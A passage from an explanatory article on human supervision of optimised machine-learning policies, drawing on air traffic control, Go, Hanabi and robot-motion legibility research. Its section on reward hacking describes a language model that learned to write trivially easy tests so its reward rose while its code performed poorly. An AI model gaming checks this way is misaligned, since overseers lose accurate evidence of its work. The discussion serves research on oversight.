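# Human-supervisable and optimised machine-learning behaviour: why learned policies can seem foreign to the people who must approve them

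## What a learned policy is, and what a supervisor has to approve

In air traffic control, a machine-learning system can propose a new heading for one of two aircraft on converging courses, and the controller has seconds to accept, amend or refuse it. The controller is responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. A system trained only to score well on a numerical measure may propose a turn that works but that the controller would not have chosen, did not expect and cannot explain. Operators of power grids and railways face similar problems, as do people who work with robots or approve the output of language models. Researchers in human-supervisable machine learning study why training for a score produces such behaviour and how designers can enable the people who must authorise it to judge it.

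In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recreated the controller's situation in a simulator with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. A software agent handled routine traffic, detected conflicts and proposed a heading for one of the two aircraft involved. The controller could execute it as given, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. The researchers timed each response in seconds from when the proposal appeared.

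### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by letting it act, scoring what happens and adjusting it towards higher scores. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) explain its terms using a task close to the controller's in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*. They work in Project Bluebird, a partnership of the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

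Their simulator advances in steps of six seconds, the interval at which British radar refreshes. At each step *t* the system receives a **state**, *S<sub>t</sub>*, a set of numbers describing the situation. For steering one aircraft along a route, the researchers used four numbers: the turn needed to face the next navigation point, the turn needed to face the one after it, the distance from the centre of the route, and the time since the last instruction. For collision avoidance they added the direction and distance of the other aircraft. A state should contain enough information that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. The system cannot respond to anything the designers leave out of the state. A controller who knows of a storm ahead, for example, is judging the same aircraft using information that is not in these numbers.

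An **action**, *A<sub>t</sub>*, is one of the options open at that step. Here there were five, small changes of heading and the option of giving no instruction. A **policy**, written π, is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state; in current systems it is often a neural network. After the action the system receives a **reward**, *R<sub>t+1</sub>*, a single number that scores the step. The **return** is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the run, usually with later rewards marked down:

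*G<sub>t</sub>* = *R<sub>t+1</sub>* + γ*R<sub>t+2</sub>* + γ²*R<sub>t+3</sub>* + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one minute (ten steps) after the next one counts for about 35 per cent of its full value at γ = 0.9 and about 90 per cent at γ = 0.99. A high γ therefore favours policies that take a poor step now for a better total later, but a supervisor who looks only at the present step sees the poor step without the later gain.

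Training repeats the task over many simulated flights. In the method that Carvell and colleagues used, a second function predicts the return from each state, and the algorithm shifts the policy, by a limited amount each time, towards actions that did better than predicted. Training takes no account of how people work unless the designers build that in. A human controller would say "turn left 30 degrees" once, where a policy built on small adjustments may issue three separate turns of ten degrees. The difference has little effect on the aircraft, but every instruction takes up the pilot's and controller's attention and time on the radio frequency. Carvell and colleagues therefore subtracted reward for issuing instructions, and added a program that merges a burst of small turns into one command before it is sent. In what follows, an *optimised policy* is one whose training maximises return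 with no such term for how people would act or what they understand.

### Rules, imitation and reinforcement

Engineers can also write a policy by hand. Carvell and colleagues name ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, as the most mature rules-based system for automating control decisions. A reader can in principle trace a proposal from such a system back to the line that produced it. But written rules hold only for situations that the engineers foresaw, and a large enough set of rules can surprise the engineers who wrote it.

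Imitation starts from records of what people did. Westin and colleagues had controllers solve conflicts by hand, then trained a neural network to match pictures of the traffic display with their solutions, sorted by which aircraft the controller turned and by how much. This brings the output close to human practice, including its good and bad habits, but it takes a lot of data. Each controller had solved 36 conflicts, too few to train a stable model of one person, so the researchers had to construct the personal versions from regularities they found in each controller's record. For the Italian group, 720 pooled solutions were enough to train a model.

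Reinforcement learning needs no human examples. Carvell and colleagues say its appeal is that it can learn from experience and discover novel solutions, and they cite AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Novel solutions also create difficulties for the supervisor who has to approve them.

Real systems mix these sources. The optimised system in Westin's simulator did not use the controllers' data and aimed only to avoid loss of separation and keep aircraft near their planned paths. But learning only tuned a hand-written algorithm, which treats other aircraft like electric charges that repel and the destination like a charge that attracts. It mainly adjusted how far apart to keep the aircraft and how far ahead to look. So a supervisor who knows that a system "uses reinforcement learning" still knows rather little about how much of its behaviour was written by hand.

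### Three objects of approval

A *supervisor* is the person who must authorise something and can refuse it. That may be a single action before the system carries it out, a whole policy before deployment, or a step that earns reward during training. All three require time, a standard of comparison and some power to refuse or amend, but in very different amounts.

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces Sheridan and Verplank's well-known scale of automation, which has two adjacent levels that apply to supervising a single action. At level 5 the computer carries out the action if the human approves. At level 6 it informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action. If the supervisor is too distracted or overloaded to respond, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

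The time available also differs widely between jobs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes decisions under tight time constraints in electricity, rail and air traffic. It also describes air traffic planning that begins up to seven days ahead, and GridOptions, a control-room tool that recommends ways to prevent congestion on the electricity grid within the next 24 hours. A supervisor with hours to decide can work out a solution and compare the proposal with it, but one with seconds may only be able to check the proposal against whatever first comes to mind, or against a fixed limit such as the five nautical miles that must separate two aircraft. As for the supervisor's power, a choice between yes and no is often too coarse, and the framework includes advisories that a human can accept, reject or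 modify. Small design choices affect this power. The Italian sessions of Westin's study had no reject button, so a controller could alter the heading or switch to a change of altitude but could not decide to move the other aircraft. The Swedish sessions added the button.

The person who approves a whole policy for use may never sit at the console and cannot look at every case. In Carvell and colleagues' steering task, four numbers describe one aircraft, and even rounded to whole units they allow about 1.6 billion combinations. Approval therefore has to rest on a sample of cases and an argument about the others. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities might ask an applicant where the boundaries of the intended operation lie, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and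 how anyone will detect degraded performance after deployment.

To assess automated agents, air traffic researchers have turned to the standards that already exist for people. Carvell and colleagues cite Machine Basic Training, a set of performance objectives for early automated agents that its developers adapted from a real curriculum for trainee controllers, and *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated assessment framework to such agents. Examiners already know how to use a human syllabus. But it relies on the assumption that a candidate who passes a few dozen exercises will behave sensibly in situations that fall between them, and that assumption is safer for a person than for a neural network.

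Approving a policy and approving its individual actions can partly substitute for each other, so the less people check individual outputs, the more rigorous the prior approval has to be. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that a tool people rely on in safety-related work without such verification should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

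When a supervisor approves **a step during training**, their judgement becomes part of the reward. Tsamados and colleagues count reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs shape its later behaviour, as an indirect form of human intervention. The approved step may have no effect on the world, but approving it makes similar steps more likely in future. The supervisor can take time over any one rating but may have to give a great many, and needs a standard for judging a step before its consequences have occurred. This power is weaker than a veto, because withholding reward makes a behaviour less likely without forbidding it. Interactive machine learning, in which a person repeatedly gives demonstrations, advice, corrections or ratings and watches the behaviour change, builds on this kind of approval.

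### Supervisability, safety and performance

*Supervisability* is how well a supervisor can judge a behaviour in the time available, and change or stop it. It depends on the policy, the person and the situation, so the same heading may be easy to supervise with two minutes to spare and impossible with five seconds. Safety concerns the harm a policy does or risks. Performance is how well the policy does its task, measured by its return or something else the operator cares about. A policy can have any one of these without the other two.

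Performance alone is perhaps the easiest to obtain by accident. Carvell and colleagues criticise an earlier air traffic system whose reward penalised only actual losses of separation, because a policy can then score well with decisions that controllers would judge extremely unsafe. For example, a policy could leave two aircraft on a collision course and always turn one away at the last moment. It would have a perfect record until an instruction failed to get through, and a controller who saw only the present heading could not tell that the turn was coming. Carvell and colleagues instead want trajectories that keep the aircraft five nautical miles apart even if nobody issues another instruction.

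A policy can be safe but impossible to supervise. Suppose it keeps all aircraft twenty miles apart by sending them on long detours, in a stream of small turns every six seconds. No one is harmed, but the flights are slow and no controller could review the turns one by one. The written rule "turn right ten degrees when another aircraft comes within six miles" is easy to supervise but unsafe. Two airliners that meet head-on at 450 knots each close the gap from six miles to five in four seconds, less than one radar refresh. Anyone qualified to approve the rule can work out in a minute that it is useless and dangerous, and refuse it.

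A safe policy needs no supervision, but people seldom know in advance that a policy is safe. Supervisability lets them find out and act on what they find. A formal right to intervene is not enough. Tsamados and colleagues cite the American Patriot missile system, which has a history of firing on friendly forces. After an investigation, the US Army acknowledged that operators commonly lost awareness of the air tracks they were supposed to be watching. They had the authority to stop the system but did not understand the situation well enough to use that authority. Good performance can make this worse, because operators more readily accept a system's output unexamined when it has worked well for a long time.

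### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act writes several of these conditions into law for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

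The weak point is the AI Act's wording on automation bias. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A warning in a manual may make a controller aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system, but the controller may still have only four seconds to decide and no basis for comparison.

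None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, they were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, it postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are published.

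The Act reaches the air traffic controller indirectly, through civil aviation's own rules. When the Commission adopts rules for AI safety components in aviation, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 14. EASA published proposed specifications for this purpose in November 2025. For power grids, much depends on whether a tool counts as a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives as an example of a safety component a system that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown. It excludes a system that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because that system only enriches the operator's decision. The two descriptions overlap, and a grid company's advisory tool could plausibly fit either.

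## Why optimisation produces behaviour people do not expect

A controller who receives a strange heading from an optimised policy may suspect a fault in the software. There may be none. Training can run exactly as its designers intended and still end in behaviour that nobody in the control room would have chosen. The usual explanation is a short argument:

- The reward has no term for the manner in which a policy does its task.
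- Many different policies score well.
- Training picks among them by score alone.
- So nothing holds the result near what people would do.

A policy may still match human practice even if nothing in its training favours doing so, either by luck or because the task has only one good solution. The conclusion is therefore more modest than it may sound, and its premises also need qualifying.

### How far the premises hold

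In the board game Go, the player who controls more territory wins, whatever the margin. Most programs that learn the game receive a reward that depends only on whether they win, so a win by half a point brings the same reward as a win by fifty. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that programs that are ahead choose suboptimal moves and often win by a small margin. Human players tend to keep maximising territory, according to a *Nature* passage quoted in the mathematics magazine *Chalkdust*, so to them the program seems to waste points.

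Designers can put manner into the reward, but they have to do it with care. If they reward the margin itself, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a high chance of winning by half a point, and the program plays worse. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a gentler change in the program KataGo. For a game that ends *x* points ahead, KataGo maximises

sign(*x*) + *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>)/*b*)

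where sign(*x*) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the margin the program currently predicts, and *b* is the width of the board. The weight *c* was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. Because the arctangent flattens out, the second term can never exceed *c*, however large the margin. The developers added it partly to make KataGo more useful to people analysing their own games, and the program still reached superhuman strength. The charge that Carvell and colleagues put on each instruction to a pilot serves a similar purpose. A reward without manner is therefore a design choice, though an easy one to make by default, since designers can charge only for habits they have thought of and can measure.

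Only some tasks have many policies that score well. A chess position may have a single winning move, but an air traffic controller separating two aircraft usually has more options, such as turning either one left or right or changing an altitude. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) treats it as well known that one objective can have several optimal policies, which visit different states or take different actions. Its experiments concern policies that behave identically and differ only internally, so they do not measure how common it is for a task to have several optimal policies that behave differently.

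The policy that training produces depends on the score, but also on the network's starting values, its size, the order of its experience and when someone stops the run. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) examined systems that predict the return of each action and take the one with the highest prediction. In a typical set-up with Atari video games, the preferred action changed in a large fraction of states within a handful of updates. Stopping slightly earlier or later would therefore have given a policy that favoured different actions in many situations. Like the score, these factors have no connection with human habit, so they do little to make the policy more familiar to a supervisor.

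### A grid with 252 shortest routes

Suppose a system must cross a grid from the bottom left corner to a point five steps right and five steps up. It can move one step at a time in any of the four directions, and each step costs 1. The shortest routes take ten steps, five of them to the right, and the number of ways to choose which five is

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252.

All 252 routes have a return of −10, so the reward gives no basis for choosing between them. Only two routes turn just once, one going all the way right and then up, the other all the way up and then right. The average route turns five times, and two routes turn after every step.

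If people find only the two single-turn routes natural, a route chosen at random from the 252 optimal ones will seem natural about 0.8 per cent of the time. Real training does not choose evenly, so this figure does not predict how often a trained system will take a natural route, but it shows how small a share of the optimal solutions the familiar ones can be. A supervisor who watches the system zigzag across the grid might look for a hidden reason that does not exist.

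If the designers add a penalty of 0.01 for each turn, the two natural routes return −10.01 and the most crooked ones −10.09. The difference is small, but it favours a natural route during training. In this case the designers have removed the oddity without lengthening the journey, which still takes ten steps.

Adding a diagonal passage in the middle of the grid, from the point two right and two up to the point three right and three up, replaces two steps with one. The natural routes run along the edges and never reach it, but 72 of the crooked routes pass through both its ends and can finish in nine steps by taking it. The straightest of these turns four times, counting the turns into and out of the passage, and returns −9.04, while the natural routes still return −10.01. To make the natural routes win again, the designers would have to penalise each turn more than a third as much as a step,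 and the system would then take ten steps instead of nine.

A crooked path can be an accident of tie-breaking or the source of a policy's improvement, and a supervisor cannot tell which by looking at it. Designers can sometimes find out by adding a small penalty for the unfamiliar feature, training again and measuring the return on the original task. The penalty removes an accidental feature without lowering that return, whereas removing a feature that produces the improvement lowers it. Until designers run this test, any general claim about whether familiar behaviour lowers performance is a guess about the task.

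### Search beyond human practice

The best-known example of a strange move that worked comes from the March 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake. Hassabis wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position to win the game. Google used AlphaGo's own data to estimate the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional who had played AlphaGo earlier, says on a Google Arts & Culture page that the move went against all conventional teaching.

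Conventional Go teaching summarises games that people have played. It saves players from considering thousands of poor moves, but it also keeps them from learning what happens after a move that teachers rule out. AlphaGo played a huge number of games against itself and strengthened whatever led to wins, so it could gather evidence about moves that are almost absent from human records. In another example from DeepMind, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line from the edge. Go players have a saying that there is only defeat on the second line, and most would have rejected the sequence at once. AlphaGo gained little territory from it but kept its opponent's stones apart, and slowly turned that into a winning advantage.

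These oddities seem to be the source of the gain. The evidence is less complete than the fame of move 37 suggests, because nobody can replay the game to see whether a conventional move would have been worse, and AlphaGo won four of the five games, so it might have won this one anyway. A rare move is also not necessarily an inhuman one. In the fourth game, Lee answered with move 78, which Google also rated at 1 in 10,000, and it won him the game. Human experts sometimes depart from established practice, but they can usually be asked for a reason, and they belong to a community that will argue about it.

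### Conventions that only the training partners share

Go has one winner and one loser, so a player doesn't need to be understandable to the opponent. In cooperative tasks, a policy can instead seem foreign because it learned to work with a different partner from the one it has now.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with a game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking, and score a point only if they choose the same one. Two copies trained together soon settle on a lever, say the fourth, and score every time. A second pair, trained separately, may settle on the ninth. If a player from the first pair then plays with one from the second, they score nothing, although both learned an optimal policy. Hu and colleagues then make one lever stand out by reducing its score to 0.9. Players who have not trained together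 do best to choose that lever, since guessing among the other nine scores only 0.11 on average. Self-play, or training with a copy of oneself, leads away from it because the other levers are worth more.

In the card game Hanabi, two players try to build five coloured stacks, each from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each sees the other's cards but not their own. A player can spend a token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Bard, Foerster and colleagues explain in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) that there are too few tokens to identify every card the team needs to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than colour or number. If someone points out a single red card, the partner may infer that it is playable now, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise.

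In self-play, any code works as long as both copies use it. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from a different training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The agent used a method called SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), then the most successful form of reinforcement learning for the game. They also tested a variant with an auxiliary task, in which the network had to predict whether each card was playable, and their own method, other-play. Other-play shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so that a code such as "blue means discard" no longer works. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected the published scores:

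| Agent | With itself (self-play) | With separately trained partners (cross-play) | With people (human-play) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | no score |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-play, with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The self-play scores are almost identical and do not predict how well the agents play with other partners. SAD's score falls from 24.0 to 3.0 when its partner comes from another run of the same method. The auxiliary task recovers most of that loss, apparently by making agents rely more on what hints literally reveal, but the agent still scores only 9.2 with people. Agents from separate runs share a training method and many resulting habits that people lack, so success with other agents is weak evidence of success with a human partner.

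The cross-play scores leave out the worst model in each group. With that model included, they are 2.5, 17.7 and 22.1. The human scores come from 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with each of two agents and none with another person, so part of the shortfall may be due to their own play. The comparison between the agents is more reliable, because both played the same shuffled decks with different people. Other-play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. However, Siu and colleagues found that players preferred a rule-based program to other-play as a partner, although scores did not differ significantly.

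In self-play, other-play scored 24.06 points, against 24.09 for the same method without it, so much of the private code could be removed with almost no loss in score. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, replacing human players with programs that imitate them, built from more than 100,000 two-player games. With these stand-ins, an ordinary self-play agent averaged 10.2 and other-play 13.9. The best method, off-belief learning, reached 21.0 without any human data. It first trains an agent to interpret a partner's past actions only by their literal content, then lets later versions infer more. This result is evidence against the idea that only imitation can make a policy compatible with people.

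Conventions are familiar to people, who rely on them more than these agents do. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculated how often each played card should fail if the player knew only what the hints and visible cards literally reveal, then subtracted how often it did fail. The difference was 26.2 percentage points for human pairs from an online community that teaches its own conventions, and 21.7 for the most advanced off-belief agent, although the agent scored higher on average (24.2 against 18.5). The larger difference for people came mainly from a trick in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play another. No version of the agent learned to use this trick, so it would presumably look as strange to agent designers who had never met the community as "blue means discard" looks to a club player.

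Hand-written programs can also confuse people. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, reanalysed games between people and three such programs. Based on literal information alone, the cards people played had a similar predicted failure rate with all three, between 38 and 41 per cent. The actual rate ranged from 14.4 per cent with a program that chose hints by reasoning about intentions to 34.4 per cent with one that did not. A partner can therefore confuse people by lacking conventions they expect, as well as by inventing its own, and both can happen without an optimised policy.

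### Discovery, error or reward hacking

Commentators could eventually call move 37 brilliant because the rules of Go determine who has won, and the reward measures exactly that. But not all of AlphaGo's strange moves were good. According to Hassabis's match report, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), it made a mistake at move 79 of the fourth game. It later played threats that the Go programmer Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, describes as easy to refute. An early move in the fifth game looked like a mistake to commentators but might have been creative. Even when the reward is exact, a strange move may be a discovery or an ordinary error by an imperfect policy, and the rest of the game gives some evidence of which it was.

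Outside games, the reward usually only approximates what the designers want. This makes *reward hacking* possible, where the policy earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses AlphaGo's move 37 to make the point that a high-scoring strategy people cannot understand may be a good one that nobody had found, or a bad one that the reward scores wrongly in an unfamiliar situation.

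If the passage in the grid were a simulator bug and the real floor had a wall there, the crooked route would still return −9 before the penalty for turns. When a discovery and a reward hack would both produce a high return, seeing a high return does not change the odds between them. More training does not help, because a more thorough search finds more good strategies but also more places where the reward is too high, and selecting the highest score favours both.

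Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. They rewarded it for tests that were valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, for example because they all had the same answer. Its reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. Because each test was correct, a reviewer who checked them one by one would have found nothing to reject.

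The separate tests exposed the problem because they measured success in a way that training had not rewarded. Supervisors need evidence of that kind, an explanation they can verify, or training that rewards only steps they already understand, which has its own drawbacks. An air traffic controller looking at an unexpected heading has only seconds to judge it and may have none of these. If the policy learned in a simulator where aircraft turn slightly faster than real ones, it might propose late turns that work only in the simulator. On the controller's display, those turns would look much like a bold but sound solution.

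### Models that start from human behaviour

Most of these examples involve agents that learned without human data. Large language models are trained first on a very large amount of human text and then with reinforcement learning, so one might expect their behaviour to start close to human behaviour and stay there.

The grid example suggests that this objection is partly right. A system that begins by imitating people who walk right and then up already has a ten-step route. If the diagonal passage is closed, no other route scores better, so the reward does not push the system off this one, although random drift may still move it. Starting from human behaviour can therefore prevent much of the oddity that could be removed without lowering the return. If the passage is open, however, and training explores enough to find it, leaving the human route raises the return. A human starting point does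 not prevent oddity that raises the return, or reward hacking, because in both cases the reward favours departing from human behaviour.

AlphaGo, the program that played Move 37, itself began this way. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, the developers trained its networks on 30 million moves by human experts until the networks could predict the human move 57 per cent of the time. They then used self-play because they wanted to beat the best players, not just imitate them. The model that learned to write easy tests, a version of Google's Gemini, had also learned from human text first. Dizdarević and colleagues found that Hanabi agents that started from imitation, with nothing to keep them close to it, ended up weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

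Human text is also broader than the practice of any one group. In the same Hanabi challenge, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.4 points in two-player games, and 9.9 when its instructions described the community's conventions. In three-player games it scored about 14.5, slightly outperforming every other method tested. The researchers ran only 100 games per condition, and later models have far surpassed DeepSeek-R1, so the scores may soon mean little. But an air traffic controller needs a system that fits the procedures of a particular control room, and a model can write fluent English about air traffic without having learned those procedures.

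Reviewers also cannot tell from familiar behaviour whether the reward was right. A set of easy tests looks like the work of a hurried programmer, so a reviewer might approve it.

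## What it means for behaviour to seem foreign

Strange behaviour can be good, as AlphaGo's move 37 was, so it helps to ask what exactly a supervisor who finds it strange is complaining about. A controller who dislikes a proposed heading might mean any of four things:

- "I would not have done that." The heading differs from the controller's own solution, so *conformance* is low.
- "I could not have foreseen it." The controller knew what the system was trying to achieve and still did not expect this heading, so *predictability* is low.
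- "I cannot see why." The system shows too little of what it aims at and why, so *transparency* is low.
- "It is wrong." The heading leads to a loss of separation, a needless delay or some other bad result.

Conformance, predictability and transparency depend partly on who is looking. Whether two aircraft will pass too close does not.

### How the complaints come apart

Suppose an air traffic controller always turns the slower of two aircraft, while the colleague beside him always turns the faster one and has explained why. He would not have chosen the instructions she gives, but he can predict them, he knows her reasons, and the instructions work.

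Suppose a system finds two equally good headings, displays both with its reasons and picks one at random. If it picks the controller's favourite, the heading is familiar, explained and right, but the controller could not have foreseen it. Foresight also depends on what people believe about whoever is acting. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book about planning systems, gives the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move. A strong player might have chosen the same move and would still be surprised to see a toddler make it. Conversely, a controller who has watched a system make the same odd turn fifty times can predict the next one without ever wanting to make it themselves.

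A system may also propose the heading that the controller expected and would have chosen, without giving a reason. The missing reason hardly matters if the heading is right, but it may matter the next time, because the controller doesn't know whether the system took account of a third aircraft or didn't need to.

Finally, imagine a system that has learned to imitate an air traffic controller who allows too little for wind. It proposes the turn he would have made and displays his usual reasons. He expects the proposal, understands it and approves it, and the aircraft pass too close. The proposal's only fault is that it is wrong, and nothing about it prompts him to object in time.

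### Predictability and legibility in robot motion

Roboticists have expressed some of these ideas mathematically. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictability from *legibility*, which is how well an observer can infer a robot's goal from its behaviour. The two involve inferences in opposite directions. Someone who knows that a robot is going to pick up a certain cup expects its arm to follow a certain path. Someone who only sees the arm start to move has to guess which cup it is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this distinction to handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual hand, as their friends would expect, and make an effort to write clearly only when someone else has to read the result.

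Their model assumes that observers expect a robot to act efficiently. A cost *C* measures inefficiency, for example by the length of a path, and the probability of a path given the goal falls exponentially as its cost rises:

*P*(path | goal) ∝ exp(−*C*(path))

A predictable path is one with a high probability on this measure. For legibility, the model applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to the part of the path that the observer has seen. Let *S* be the starting point, *Q* the point the hand has reached, and *V<sub>G</sub>*(*x*) the lowest cost of getting from a point *x* to the goal *G*. Then, after an approximation that considers only the cheapest way of finishing the movement,

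*P*(*G* | path so far) ∝ *P*(*G*) · exp(−[*C*(path so far) + *V<sub>G</sub>*(*Q*) − *V<sub>G</sub>*(*S*)])

The part in square brackets measures the detour, which is the extra cost of reaching *G* by way of this path instead of directly. Observers favour the goal for which the movement so far is the smallest detour. A path's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal along the path, weighted towards the early part because a hint is more useful before the hand arrives.

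To see the two pull apart, put a robot's hand at the point (0, 0) and two cups at (−7, 24) and (7, 24), measured in centimetres. Each cup is 25 cm from the hand, and they stand 14 cm apart. The robot wants the one on the right. Let each centimetre cost 1, and let the observer start out thinking both cups equally likely. The robot can spend its first 5 cm in different ways and then go straight to the cup:

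| First 5 cm | Whole path | Probability of the path, compared with the direct one | Probability of the right-hand cup after 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the cup | 25.0 cm | 1 | 72% |
| Leaning right, to (4, 3) | 26.2 cm | 0.30 | 92% |
| Sideways, to (5, 0) | 29.1 cm | 0.02 | 94% |

The leaning path, through (4, 3), adds 1.2 cm to the trip to the right-hand cup and 3.7 cm to the trip to the left-hand one. The odds on the right-hand cup are therefore exp(3.7 − 1.2), or about 12 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. The direct path is the most predictable of the three and the least legible. A slight lean adds about a centimetre of movement and makes the goal much clearer. Going sideways adds only two more percentage points, and hardly anyone would expect that path.

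If designers train only for legibility, the model can exaggerate the robot's motion without limit. Real observers may then stop considering which cup the robot is reaching for and decide that it is broken or has some other goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore capped how far a path could depart from the expected one. Within the cap, exaggeration helped people read the robot's intent, and beyond it their confidence fell significantly. Legibility can also reduce a safety margin. In one of their 2014 examples, the most legible path runs closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that route makes it clearer which of the two goals the robot is heading for.

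Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between legible and predictable motion with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored nothing, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. These viewers averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Other viewers imagined the path in advance and then rated how well the video matched it. For the dot and the human, the direct, predictable path matched better, as the model predicts.

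The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came from the side. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula may have been sound, but the researchers had used the wrong cost function, since these people did not expect an unfamiliar machine to take the shortest path. To work out how predictable a policy is, designers also need to know what the supervisor expects of the machine, which probably changes as the supervisor gets to know it.

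In air traffic control, the overall goal is seldom in doubt, so predictability may matter more than legibility. But with several aircraft on the display, a slight right turn could be a response to either of two conflicts, or the start of a shortcut. An earlier and larger turn would make its purpose clear sooner but lengthen the flight. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) extends the mathematics of legibility from arm movements to more general plans like these, which consist of separate actions. It adds that a plan has to be legible in the observer's model of the task, which may differ from the planner's.

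### Explicability: distance from the expected plan

Research on planning has a related measure called *explicability*. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, introduce it with a robot that has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its cheapest plan. The researchers propose that a planner should instead minimise

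cost(plan) + α · distance(plan, expected plan)

where the expected plan is the one that the human observer anticipates, and α sets how much expectations count. Suppose breaking the bulbs costs 1 and getting to the switch costs 4, and that the distance from what people expect is 6 for the bulbs and 0 for the switch. The totals are then 1 + 6α and 4, so the robot uses the switch as soon as α is more than 0.5.

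The designers forgot to give the bulbs a value, but the distance term makes up for this because nobody expects a helper to smash things. The same term would also penalise a plan that is far from what the observer expects because it is better than anything they had thought of.

The expected plan exists only in someone's head, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance indirectly. They ask people to watch a plan unfold and label each action with the task it seems to serve. One simple measure of explicability is the share of actions that receive a label. In their example, a rover has to put something in a storage area and observe two locations. It drives to a neighbouring square and straight back, and an observer cannot connect the return trip with any task. A plan of eight actions with one unlabelled would score 7/8. A statistical model can learn from enough labelled plans to predict how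 people would label new ones, and the planner can use its predictions.

A plan can be explicable or predictable without being both. Suppose explicability is measured by a plan's distance from the nearest route the observer would accept. On the grid with 252 shortest routes, an observer who accepts any ten-step route will find all 252 explicable but have little hope of predicting which one the system will take. Explicability also differs from conformance, since someone may fully expect a robot to carry six hot plates at once but would never try it themselves.

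Researchers use these words inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues use "predictability" for how easily an observer can guess the next task, and note that this is closer to what motion researchers call legibility. Anyone comparing results across the two fields has to check which inference the experimenters measured.

### The MAHALO table, and the question it omits

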